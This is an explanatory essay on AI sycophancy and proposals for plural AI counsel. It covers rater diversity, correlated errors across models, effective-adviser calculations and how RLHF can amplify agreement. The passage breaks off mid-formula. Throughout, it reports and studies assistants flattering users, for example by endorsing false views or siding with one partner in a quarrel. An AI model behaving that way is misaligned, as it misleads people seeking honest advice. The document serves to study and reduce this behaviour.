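# Proposals to keep AI advice plural: varied raters, differing models, and whether they reduce shared flattery

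## What is plural AI counsel, and what threatens it?

Plural AI counsel is advice from AI assistants in which a person can find more than one reasonable opinion, or more than one independent judgement of the same problem. AI assistants are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. They run on large language models, which are programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text. People who want to keep this advice plural are worried because a few companies supply much of it and because those companies' assistants tend to agree with whoever is asking.

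ChatGPT and Gemini have very large audiences. OpenAI told reporters in late 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. That was up from the 900 million the company reported in February. Much of the growth came in the autumn. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying that ChatGPT went from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in two months. The Gemini app reached 1 billion monthly users in October, according to Alphabet's chief executive in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That was 350 million more than a year before, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The two figures can't be added together, because one is weekly and the other monthly,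 and many people use both products.

Most of this use is not for life advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 and found that roughly 6% came from people asking what they should do in their own lives. Three quarters of those concerned health, work, relationships or money. If ChatGPT's users asked for guidance at the same rate, and each held only one conversation a week, they would make about 72 million such requests weekly. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because Claude's users are not a representative sample.

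### Sycophancy and what resembles it

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, trace the word "sycophancy" to ancient Athens, where a *sukophantēs* made false accusations for personal advantage. It now means servile flattery. In an AI assistant, sycophancy (or flattery, used here as a synonym) is agreeing with, praising or deferring to a user when the facts or the situation do not warrant it. This definition describes the answer and does not require the model to have a motive.

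Suppose a user tells an assistant that they have had enough of their job, have no savings or other offer, and plan to resign tomorrow, then asks if that is the right call. Answering "yes, it sounds like it" would be sycophantic; Anthropic uses nearly this case as an illustration. If the user had a signed contract elsewhere and six months' rent in the bank, the same answer would be warranted agreement. Politeness is different from both, because the assistant can say that the job sounds exhausting and then ask how the user will pay the rent, without weakening its advice.

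In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) define this boundary by three conditions, all of which must hold: the user gives a cue, such as a belief, a wish or a self-image; the answer shifts toward the cue; and the shift damages what they call epistemic integrity, for example by dropping a needed correction or leaving out a relevant alternative. In the resignation case, the plan is the cue, the "yes" is the shift, and the failure to ask about rent is the damage.

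A model can praise a user without agreeing with them. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, which is whether a model adopts the user's position, from praise, which is how favourably it evaluates the position or the person. For example, an assistant could call a user brave for thinking of resigning and still advise against it.

Personalization is harder to separate from sycophancy. It adapts answers to a user through a stored profile, a memory of past conversations or training specific to that user. If a user is thinking of resigning from a job, advice is better when it takes account of the two children and mortgage recorded in their profile. But if the assistant views resigning more favorably because the profile shows that the user admires people who take risks, it is reflecting the user's attitude, which is no evidence that resigning is a good idea.

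Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how often this happens. They used 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement, each from one of 953 invented users, and counted a reply as inappropriate agreement only when it failed to challenge a claim that called for it. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the message raised the rate by about 7 percentage points. A conversation revealing a different person's character also raised it, while a long stretch of neutral analytical text lowered it slightly. So some of the effect comes from personal context even when it doesn't fit the user. An automated grader judged the replies, and it matched the majority of human labels 92% of the time on a test set of 299.

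All of this assumes that somebody can tell what the facts warrant, which is often difficult with advice. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) avoids the problem by testing only questions that have a correct answer, and only where the model gives that answer to a neutral prompt. A question such as whether to resign has no answer key, but a researcher can ask it twice, keeping the facts the same and changing only the opinion that the user states.

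Suppose the researcher scores the advice from 0 (stay) to 10 (resign). The assistant's answer scores 8 when the user leans toward resigning and 4 when the user leans toward staying. Half the difference, 2 points, is the model's user-dependent agreement, meaning how far its answer moves toward the user's stated view. The midpoint of the two answers is 6. If a sound adviser would have said 5, the model also has a fixed lean of 1 point toward resigning, which affects every user equally. A user's wish to leave is some evidence that the job is bad, so the ideal movement may be a little above zero, but it is hard to see how it could be as much as 2 points.

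Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how common sycophancy is in ordinary use. Its automated classifier found it in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back on Claude's first answer and 9% when they did not.

### How a company makes an assistant

An AI assistant begins with pretraining, in which a company trains a network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous collection of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document in almost any voice. It reflects many opinions and has no settled way of giving advice. Developers usually train it on examples of helpful dialogue before any further training.

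Then a rater sees a request and two possible answers and picks the better one. The instructions vary. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe three well-known collections of such preference data. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena gathers votes from the public on an open website. Community Alignment asks people in five countries to choose among four answers, and its designers built it to study how values differ.

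The company uses these choices to train a reward model, a second model that takes a request and an answer and returns a score. Training adjusts the reward model until it scores the answers raters preferred higher than the ones they rejected. Because human comparisons are slow and expensive, the company then uses the reward model to score answers that no rater has seen.

In the last step, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers normally add a penalty to keep the assistant from drifting too far from where it started. The procedure from comparisons onward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A common alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the preference data, raising the probability of each preferred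 answer relative to the rejected one.

Either way, the assistant learns what raters like. If raters tend to like even undeserved agreement, the training will reward flattery along with everything else they like. This training also affects plurality. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position*, a roadmap for what they call pluralistic alignment, that RLHF implicitly fits a model to the "average" human preference and so treats disagreement among people as noise.

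### One adviser and a billion rulers

AI flattery only partly resembles the flattery of a ruler surrounded by yes-men. A court's many flatterers all defer to the opinion of one ruler, and when that opinion is wrong, people outside the court can often see it and say so.

A single AI model answers hundreds of millions of people, so a weakness left by its training turns up in every conversation that touches on it. Human advisers also make plenty of mistakes, but one friend is too cautious and another too reckless, so a good deal of the bad advice across a whole town cancels out. Much less of it cancels out when everyone shares the same adviser.

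The other difference is that each listener hears agreement with a different view. If a couple quarrel and each partner privately asks the same assistant about it, both could come away with a verdict in their favour, and each could reasonably take it for an outsider's opinion. Anthropic found cases in which Claude agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. The yes-men all repeat one error, which an opponent can find and rebut, but an assistant that agrees with each user spreads no single falsehood that anyone could correct.

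A second opinion is the natural remedy for an AI's flattery, but it works only if the second adviser does not flatter the user in the same way. Correlated flattery occurs when several models flatter the same user, so that consulting all of them does not correct the error. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that all eleven models they tested affirmed users excessively, so consulting a second assistant does not guarantee a correction.

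### What "plural" can mean

Proposals for plural AI counsel use "plural" in at least three senses, and counsel can easily be plural in one sense but not the others.

"Several providers" means several companies or public bodies, each training and offering its own model. Three providers might still hire raters from the same pool and give them the same instructions, in which case their models would behave in much the same way. "Several opinions" means that a user can encounter more than one reasonable view, which a single model could in principle provide. "Several sources of feedback" means that the judgements used in training come from different kinds of people, or from something other than whether a rater likes an answer.

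A change in feedback can matter even when there is only one provider. To reduce flattery about relationships, Anthropic wrote artificial scenarios in which users push back, had Claude produce two answers to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade them against the company's written principles. The next model, Opus 4.7, showed half its predecessor's rate of sycophancy in relationship guidance, without any new company or new range of opinion being involved. Much else changed between the two models, and Anthropic says it cannot attribute the drop to the new training data.

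Sorensen and colleagues define three forms that plurality of opinion can take within one model. The question of whether to resign before finding another job can illustrate all three.

An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the "Overton window", political science's term for the ideas that the public regards as acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. Such a model might answer a question about resigning with, "Many advisers would tell you to find the next job first. Others would say to leave now if the work is harming your health, and some would ask for unpaid leave before deciding." The risk is false balance, presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. Sorensen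 and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that the models of the time did this badly.

A steerable pluralistic model answers faithfully from a chosen perspective, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value. If steered toward financial caution, it might answer, "Stay until you have six months of expenses saved." Somebody has to decide which perspectives are allowed, and a perspective defined too broadly becomes a stereotype.

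Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer to a question as often as a chosen population would. If 70% of working adults in a country would say "stay" and 30% "resign", the model says "stay" in about seven replies out of ten. This suits a researcher piloting a survey, but it is an odd way to advise an individual, who gets a single reply picked at random.

None of these definitions covers how an answer should respond to the user's own opinion. An Overton answer can list every option and still describe the user's own most warmly. If users can choose a model's perspective, each can steer it toward the view they already hold, and the result will look much like flattery. A model can also meet the distributional definition by agreeing with everyone. If 70% of the people asking lean toward staying, such a model will say "stay" 70% of the time. Across all its conversations, its answers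 match the spread of opinion exactly, even though it has only repeated each person's view without advising anyone.

### The proposals

The main proposals for keeping AI counsel plural fall into eight families:

- Companies recruit more varied raters, from more countries and more political and social groups.
- Developers build reward models that keep a record of disagreement among raters instead of averaging it away.
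- Developers fit a model to the values of a particular group, or let the group steer it.
- Assistants set out the range of expert opinion on a question, with the support for each view.
- Governments protect competition among providers, in the hope that a more candid assistant can win customers.
- Rules on switching and interoperability let users move to another assistant without losing their history and settings.
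- Countries or regions build or commission sovereign models to serve their own languages, laws or values.
- Public bodies fund a model that does not depend on pleasing its users for income.

The proposals differ a great deal in cost and in who would have to act, but the question for each is whether it changes how far answers bend toward the user, or only which opinions a model holds and whose name is on it. A sovereign model, for instance, might replace a foreign model's fixed lean with a domestic one. That could be well worth having, but the model might still tell each partner in a quarrelling couple that they are right.

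## When does a second AI adviser count as independent?

A second opinion helps when the second adviser makes different mistakes from the first. If both err in the same direction, the person asking may only become more confident in the error. So whether another AI model counts as independent depends on where its errors come from.

The assistant in the resignation example had a fixed lean of 1 point and a user-dependent agreement of 2. Its error was therefore 1 + 2 = 3 points for the user who leaned toward leaving, and 1 − 2 = −1 for the user who leaned toward staying. More generally, let s stand for the user's stated view, +1 for one side and −1 for the other. The error of model i is then

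dᵢ + λᵢ·s

where dᵢ is the model's fixed lean and λᵢ its user-dependent agreement. Where the user's opinion is itself some evidence, λ here counts only the movement beyond what that evidence justifies.

### What averaging removes

Suppose the user asks n models and averages their answers. The fixed leans tend to cancel, because one model is too keen on resigning and another too cautious. If the leans are independent and centred on zero, with variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n, which shrinks as n grows. The flattery doesn't cancel. All the models hear the same user, so s is the same for each of them, and every flattering model moves the same way. The mean squared error of the averaged answer (the average of the squared misses, so that overshooting and undershooting both count) is

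σ²/n + λ̄²

where λ̄ is the average λ of the models consulted.

Suppose the leans have variance 1 and every model's flattery, λ, is 1. The error is then 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 with five models and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 with ten, so adding five advisers reduces it by 0.1. Keeping five models and halving λ reduces it by 0.75, to 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45.

| Models consulted | λ of each | Mean squared error | Correlation of errors | Effective number of advisers |
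|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 | n/a | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

The last column comes from a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys. Each flattering model's error has a variance of 2 across many users, 1 from its own lean and 1 from the shared pull of the user's opinion, so the errors of any two models have a correlation ρ of 1/2. Kish's formula gives the number of truly independent advisers who would be worth as much as n correlated ones:

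n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For five models, that is 5/3, or about 1.7. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, which is 2 here, so a user who consulted a thousand of these models would still have fewer than two independent advisers.

Comparing the answers won't reveal the problem either. When two models have the same λ, the flattery cancels out, so their answers differ only as much as their leans do. A user who gets 7, 8 and 8 from three assistants sees close agreement but can't tell whether the right answer was 8 or 5. Taking a vote doesn't solve this. Hu and Qu (2026) found in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* that majority voting can amplify the error when every model on a panel sees the same misleading message.

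### Three ways to lower shared flattery

A proposal can lower the flattery term, λ̄, by making models bend less toward the user's view, by adding advisers that push against the user, or by hiding the user's view from the models. A proposal that does none of these may still improve the advisers' leans or make them more varied, but it leaves the flattery unchanged.

Models can clearly be made less likely to defer to users, since some already are. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 240 short moral stories and asked whether each narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. After the model answered, they added a line in which the user asserted the opposite verdict, then had the model answer again. A matched control omitted only that line. Compared with this control, a fairly confident user opinion raised the rate of switching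 by 38 percentage points in GPT-5 mini and by about 26 in Claude Sonnet 5, but did not change it in Claude Opus 5.

But λ can vary within a single model. When the user disputed the answer without offering a verdict, GPT-5 mini moved by only 5 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved most, by 22. The models' ranking under this kind of pressure was almost unrelated to their ranking when the user stated an opinion, so a model that resists a stated opinion may still change its answer when someone questions it. The effect of a mildly worded opinion was also about 40 points larger on stories where a model's own repeated answers were split than on stories it always judged the same way. This is unfortunate because people usually want a second opinion on close calls.

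A classic economic argument for adding advisers with opposing biases comes from Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001). It studies a decision maker who consults two perfectly informed experts in turn, each of whom wants to pull the decision away from what is best for the decision maker. Consulting the second expert never helps if both want to pull the decision the same way, but always helps if they want to pull it in opposite directions. Letting opposed experts rebut each other can bring out everything they know. Roughly, an expert who wants a bigger budget has no reason to expose another's exaggeration in favour of a bigger budget, but an expert who wants a smaller one does.

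Flattering models put each user in the bad case, because they are all biased toward whatever that user already favours, whether resigning or staying. Choosing two models with opposite fixed leans may not help. If their leans are +1 and −1 and both have λ = 2, a user who wants to resign gets errors of +3 and +1, so both models err toward resigning. Under the theorem, the user needs an adviser with a negative λ, one that argues against whatever the user favours.

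The theorem doesn't apply exactly here, because its experts know the truth and choose what to reveal, so they have no random errors for averaging to reduce. In the algebra above, a second flatterer helps a little, cutting the error from 2 to 1.5. If one adviser in five has λ = −1 and the rest have λ = 1, the average λ falls to 0.6 and the error to 0.56, but a panel with too many contrarians would lean against the user's view even when the user was right. Krishna and Morgan add, in an earlier version of their paper, that a cabinet of extremists is of no value.

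Hiding the user's view targets s directly. A user can leave their opinion out of the question, or ask the same model twice, arguing a different side each time, and average the two answers. In the algebra, the second method cancels λ exactly, because the average of d + λ and d − λ is d. The model's own lean remains, but averaging in answers from other models can help reduce it.

Some evidence suggests that models judge an opinion more severely when they aren't replying to the person who holds it. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' evaluations of an opinion on its own with their replies to a user who held it. Where Llama 3.3 had disagreed in the independent evaluation, it partly agreed in 47% of its replies to users. Where it had partly agreed, it fully agreed in 40%. GPT-5 more often stopped taking a position.

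Attributing an opinion to someone else may not be enough, though. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models also shift toward claims the prompt attributes to someone other than the user, and shift further when the source seems reliable. When such a source contradicts the user, they side with the source more often than with the user. So writing "my friend thinks I should resign" probably does little to keep that opinion from influencing the answer. These results also limit what can be inferred from λ, which measures how far an answer shifts. Part of the shift may come from a general habit of absorbing whatever is in the prompt, with no special deference to the user, but the user is no better off either way.

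In practice, the hardest part of getting an independent second opinion is describing the situation neutrally. Someone who has decided to resign will describe their bad manager at length and forget to mention their pension, and a model can infer from this that they want to resign.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The algebra so far rests on the optimistic assumption that fixed leans are independent. A good deal of research suggests that they are not, at least when models answer test questions.

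*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline by measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. On the HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, they did so 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors.

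More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies and architectures. This matters because people seeking a second opinion would naturally choose among the best assistants. Choosing a different company's model can add very little independence. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

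*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used Kish's formula to convert correlations of this kind into an effective number of advisers. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with the majority view of 100 people taken as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar models could raise that number to at most about 2.6, and the first five models already provided most of that. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the correct answers.

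*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a smaller case, in which five models classified software. It estimates that their outputs had a correlation of about 0.52, which made the five worth roughly 1.6 independent evaluations. These figures are close to those of the worked example, but the correlation covers all of the models' answers, not only their errors.

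Forecasting comes closer to advice because its errors have a direction. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. All three tended to overestimate the chance of a "yes", and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By Kish's formula, three such forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those figures come from other research. Some correlation is also built into the measure, since two people who give a coin a 50% chance of heads will err in the same direction whichever way it lands. The models' common tilt toward "yes" is harder to explain this way, and it is what a shared fixed lean would produce.

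Rival companies' models may share errors if they learn from the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) separates two causes of error in a theoretical model of learning. Some errors come from the randomness of training, and training again on the same data can produce a model that gets the case right. Other errors come from the data. If a small group of well-qualified applicants is missing from the data that every lender uses, all the lenders' models may reject the same good applicant, and building more models on those data won't help. Flattery could work the same way. If raters everywhere prefer agreement, every company that trains on their choices would get a model that flatters.

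The most detailed test of which differences matter is Tieman and Markou's *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which measured shared wrong answers for all 703 pairs of 38 models on ten benchmarks. Because some wrong options are more tempting than others, they used the other 36 models' answers to estimate how often each pair would share a wrong answer by chance on each question. This is a stricter baseline than the uniform guessing Kim and colleagues assumed. They then tested whether two kinds of difference between models, measured on separate open-ended prompts, predicted fewer shared errors.

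One study compared two ways models can differ: in the meaning of their responses, and in what it calls generative-process diversity. It estimated the second with a file-compression program, on the basis that if two models' responses compress much better together than apart, the models share patterns of writing. Pairs with very different patterns had about half the excess of shared errors that the most similar pairs had (0.086 against 0.167, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 the maximum). Difference in meaning had almost no effect (0.139 for the most distant pairs and 0.141 for the closest), so two assistants can evidently express different opinions and still fail on the same questions. With meaning and ability held constant, the correlation between process diversity and shared errors was a modest −0.216, though it was negative on all ten benchmarks.

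Shared leans add to the error from flattery. If the fixed leans in the worked example had a correlation of 0.4, about the level Kohli found, averaging five models would leave an error of 0.52 from leans and 1 from flattery, for a total of 1.52 instead of 1.2. But shared leans and flattery are separate problems. These researchers measured wrong answers to questions that didn't include a user's opinion, which amounts to setting s to zero, so their results concern d and contain no information about λ.

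### How much agreement is too much?

Other studies measure how similar models' responses are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. They turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 71% to 82%, compared with 10% to 20% for responses to unrelated requests. The metaphors about time seemed to fall into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

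Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this reference makes the result look stronger than it is, because any two answers to the same request share a subject and often a format. Among pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, they found that 20% to 32% still passed the 80% similarity mark that the original study treated as convergence. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the sameness seems real. The critics also found many more than two clusters, although about 80% of the metaphors in their own sample compared time to a river. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind exists.

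Wording is an indirect sign of whether two assistants give independent advice. They can word their advice very differently and still both tell a user to resign. Using the same metaphor, such as time as a river, doesn't mean they have made the same mistake.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) takes the dispute about a fair comparison further. To say that models agree too much, a researcher needs a null model, which estimates how much they would agree if they were independent. Kim and colleagues' null model left out question difficulty. When Jo and colleagues added it and reanalysed the same leaderboards, much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

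But the researchers inferred each question's difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so their result depended on which models they included. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models looked independent, because any question they all failed counted as hard. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can make any pattern of answers look independent. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about the answer, and found that it explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. The two findings would be compatible if some questions are hard for models but easy for people, and a person seeking advice might reasonably call those questions shared blind spots.

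For someone seeking advice from several models, it hardly matters why their errors are correlated. If five models all get a question wrong because it is difficult, that person still has five wrong answers, so the plain correlation is the right input for calculating the effective number of advisers. The null model matters to someone trying to find out whether the companies' methods cause the correlation.

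This dispute mostly does not affect user-dependent agreement, because each model is compared with itself. The question stays the same and only the user's opinion changes, so detecting a change in the answer does not require a theory of how often independent models should agree.

### Does flattery itself correlate across models?

No published study seems to measure directly whether models flatter on the same questions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) come closest in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 54 models from eight companies the same 30 decision problems, such as how to invest a sum or how much to give to a stranger. Each problem came in two versions, written by users leaning opposite ways, so a model's fixed preference for one side would roughly cancel out. Another model counted the considerations in each reply that supported or opposed the user's leaning. All 54 models raised more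 considerations on the user's side.

This is enough to set a minimum level of shared flattery. If every model's average λ is above zero, so is the average of any group of them, and adding models cannot eliminate it. The minimum depends on whether the models flatter people about the same subjects, which the averages don't show. If one model flatters people about their relationships and another about their investments, consulting both would dilute the problem. If the same subjects bring out flattery in all of them, a user would find every adviser at its worst on the same question. Claude was sycophantic far more often about spirituality and relationships than about other subjects, but Anthropic's figures cover only Claude.

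*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and showed it an argument for a wrong option. The seven models abandoned their correct answers between 17.5% and 97.3% of the time. Flip rates also ranged from 21% to 81% across subjects, so there may be subjects on which models in general are easy to sway. The researchers deliberately removed social pressure, so this is evidence about yielding to arguments and only suggestive about yielding to people.

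A proper test would not be hard to design. Researchers would ask many models the same advice questions with the user leaning each way, calculate λ for every model on every question, and check whether different companies' models tend to have high or low λ on the same questions. The model replies in Conlon and Schwardmann's study already have the structure this test needs.

Their main experiment also shows why λ alone can mislead. About 1,500 people made decisions with or without first talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when it supported the person's leaning. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than people who had no chat. Most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had predicted the reverse. The most likely explanation is that the chatbot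 also raised points people had overlooked, and on problems with a correct answer it made them more accurate. Telling the chatbot to be more flattering weakened the moderating effect. The two groups no longer moved significantly closer together, but they didn't end up significantly further apart than people who had no chat either. The problems were mostly economic ones with little personal stake, and Conlon and Schwardmann caution that flattery may do more harm where a person's identity or pride is involved.

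## How does human feedback teach a model to agree with the user?

The usual explanation for why models from many companies flatter their users is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, this training can give the model a strong tendency to agree.

### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection to see whether raters preferred answers that agreed with the user. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used the labels to predict the raters' choices. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a large reward model trained on the same data.

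Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of whether raters would prefer an answer, though not always the best. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that raters only weakly preferred validating answers, and only in certain kinds of conversation.

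Sharma and colleagues also used 266 misconceptions to test the reward model with which Anthropic trained Claude 2. When a user stated a misconception, the reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with it above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts.

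### From a reward to a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when training on human feedback makes a model more sycophantic. They use an agreement indicator, A(x, y), which equals 1 if the answer y endorses the view stated or implied in the user's prompt x, and 0 if it doesn't. Since A ignores whether the view is true, they count agreement as sycophancy only when the view is false.

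They then treat training as a trade-off. The company wants answers with a high reward, r(x, y), but it also wants the assistant to stay close to the model it started from, which they call the base model. A number β sets the balance, and a higher β means more pressure to earn reward. The best solution to this trade-off gives each answer the probability

π₀(y | x) · exp(β·r(x, y)) / Z

where π₀ is the base model's probability of giving that answer and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this idealized account, training doesn't invent any new answers. It makes the high-reward ones more common.

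Suppose a user holds a false view and the base model agrees with it 40% of the time. Agreement earns a reward of 1, correction earns 0.5, and β is 2. Each agreeing answer then gets a weight of e², or about 7.39, and each correction a weight of e¹, or about 2.72. After training, the share of answers that agree is

0.4 × 7.39 / (0.4 × 7.39 + 0.6 × 2.72) ≈ 0.64

so agreement rises from 40% to about 64%. If the two rewards were swapped, it would fall to about 20%.

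The general theorem is that training changes the rate of agreement by

Cov(A, exp(β·r)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over the base model's own answers. It is positive when agreeing answers tend to have higher weights than the rest. Z is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when it covaries with the weight. The same result holds for any other trait of an answer, such as its length.

Because A is either 0 or 1, the change can also be written as

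p(1 − p)(W₁ − W₀) / Z

where p is the base model's rate of agreement, W₁ is the average weight of its agreeing answers and W₀ the average weight of its corrections. The term p(1 − p) is largest when the base model is evenly split and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same answer. This is why a model that is sure of its answer barely moves. With the same rewards as before, the results for three base models are:

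| Base model agrees | After training, β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 60% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 94% |
| 40% | 64% | 83% | 99% |

At β = 2, the model that almost never agreed with the false view still almost never does, but its certainty protects it only against moderate pressure. On close calls, a model is likely to be split, so it has little of this protection.

Average rewards don't always predict which way a model will move, because the exponential gives extra weight to very high scores. Suppose agreement always earns 1, while nine corrections in ten earn 0 and the tenth earns 3, so corrections average 0.3. At β = 0.5, agreement rises from 40% to 45%, as the averages would suggest. At β = 2, it falls to 11%, because the rare excellent corrections now account for most of the weight. A few unusually charming pieces of flattery could raise agreement in the same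 way.

### How raters' bias gets into the reward

Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the difference between two answers' scores equals the log-odds that raters prefer the first answer. The 0.5 gap in the worked example would come from raters who chose agreement over correction 62% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues' condition on rater bias uses the same quantity. For a given prompt, the condition averages the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, across all pairs of one agreeing answer and one correction. If the average is positive, the reward model scores agreement above correction on average, and training will increase sycophancy, at least when the training pressure is mild. This assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can fit the raters' choices exactly. With an imperfect fit, the conclusion still holds if the bias is large enough compared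 with the error.

Agreement can win most comparisons and still have a negative average log-odds. If raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but reject it 99% of the time in the tenth, agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet its average log-odds is slightly negative. Raters who strongly reject the worst flattery can therefore offset a mild preference for flattery in many other comparisons.

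Even a small bias among raters can matter. If raters prefer agreement by 56% to 44%, about the largest effect of any single feature in Sharma and colleagues' data, the reward gap is 0.24. At β = 2, that gap would raise the model's rate of agreement from 40% to 52%.

This bias favours whatever view the user has expressed, unlike a fixed lean towards one side. It can reward agreement whether a prompt supports a policy or opposes it, so preference data that cover both sides of a debate evenly can still teach a model to agree with users on both sides. In the terms used earlier, the bias raises λ and can leave d unchanged.

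Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons raters may favor answers that agree with the user. Raters may find a supportive answer kinder even when they don't share the user's view, or they may share the user's misconception and reward the answer that matches it. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The researchers did not test this conjecture.

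### How often do reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is by adding a user's tentative suggestion, or an objection to the model's first answer, to factual questions. In one prompt, the user asks if muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, the researchers had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

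On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, reward models gave the answers that agreed with the user a higher average score. The proportion was similar for three reward models that differed in design and ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

They next checked whether these scores predicted behaviour. A separate model generated several answers to each prompt, and the one the reward model scored highest was selected, which is another way to optimise for its scores. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the others. The model that generated the answers was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

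The 30% to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The researchers got the two kinds of answer by giving the model different instructions, so the reward models may have been responding partly to a warmer or more confident style. Some of the prompts also contain no mistake to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

### A penalty for agreement

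Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false view. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

c = max(0, (1/β) · ln(W₁/W₀))

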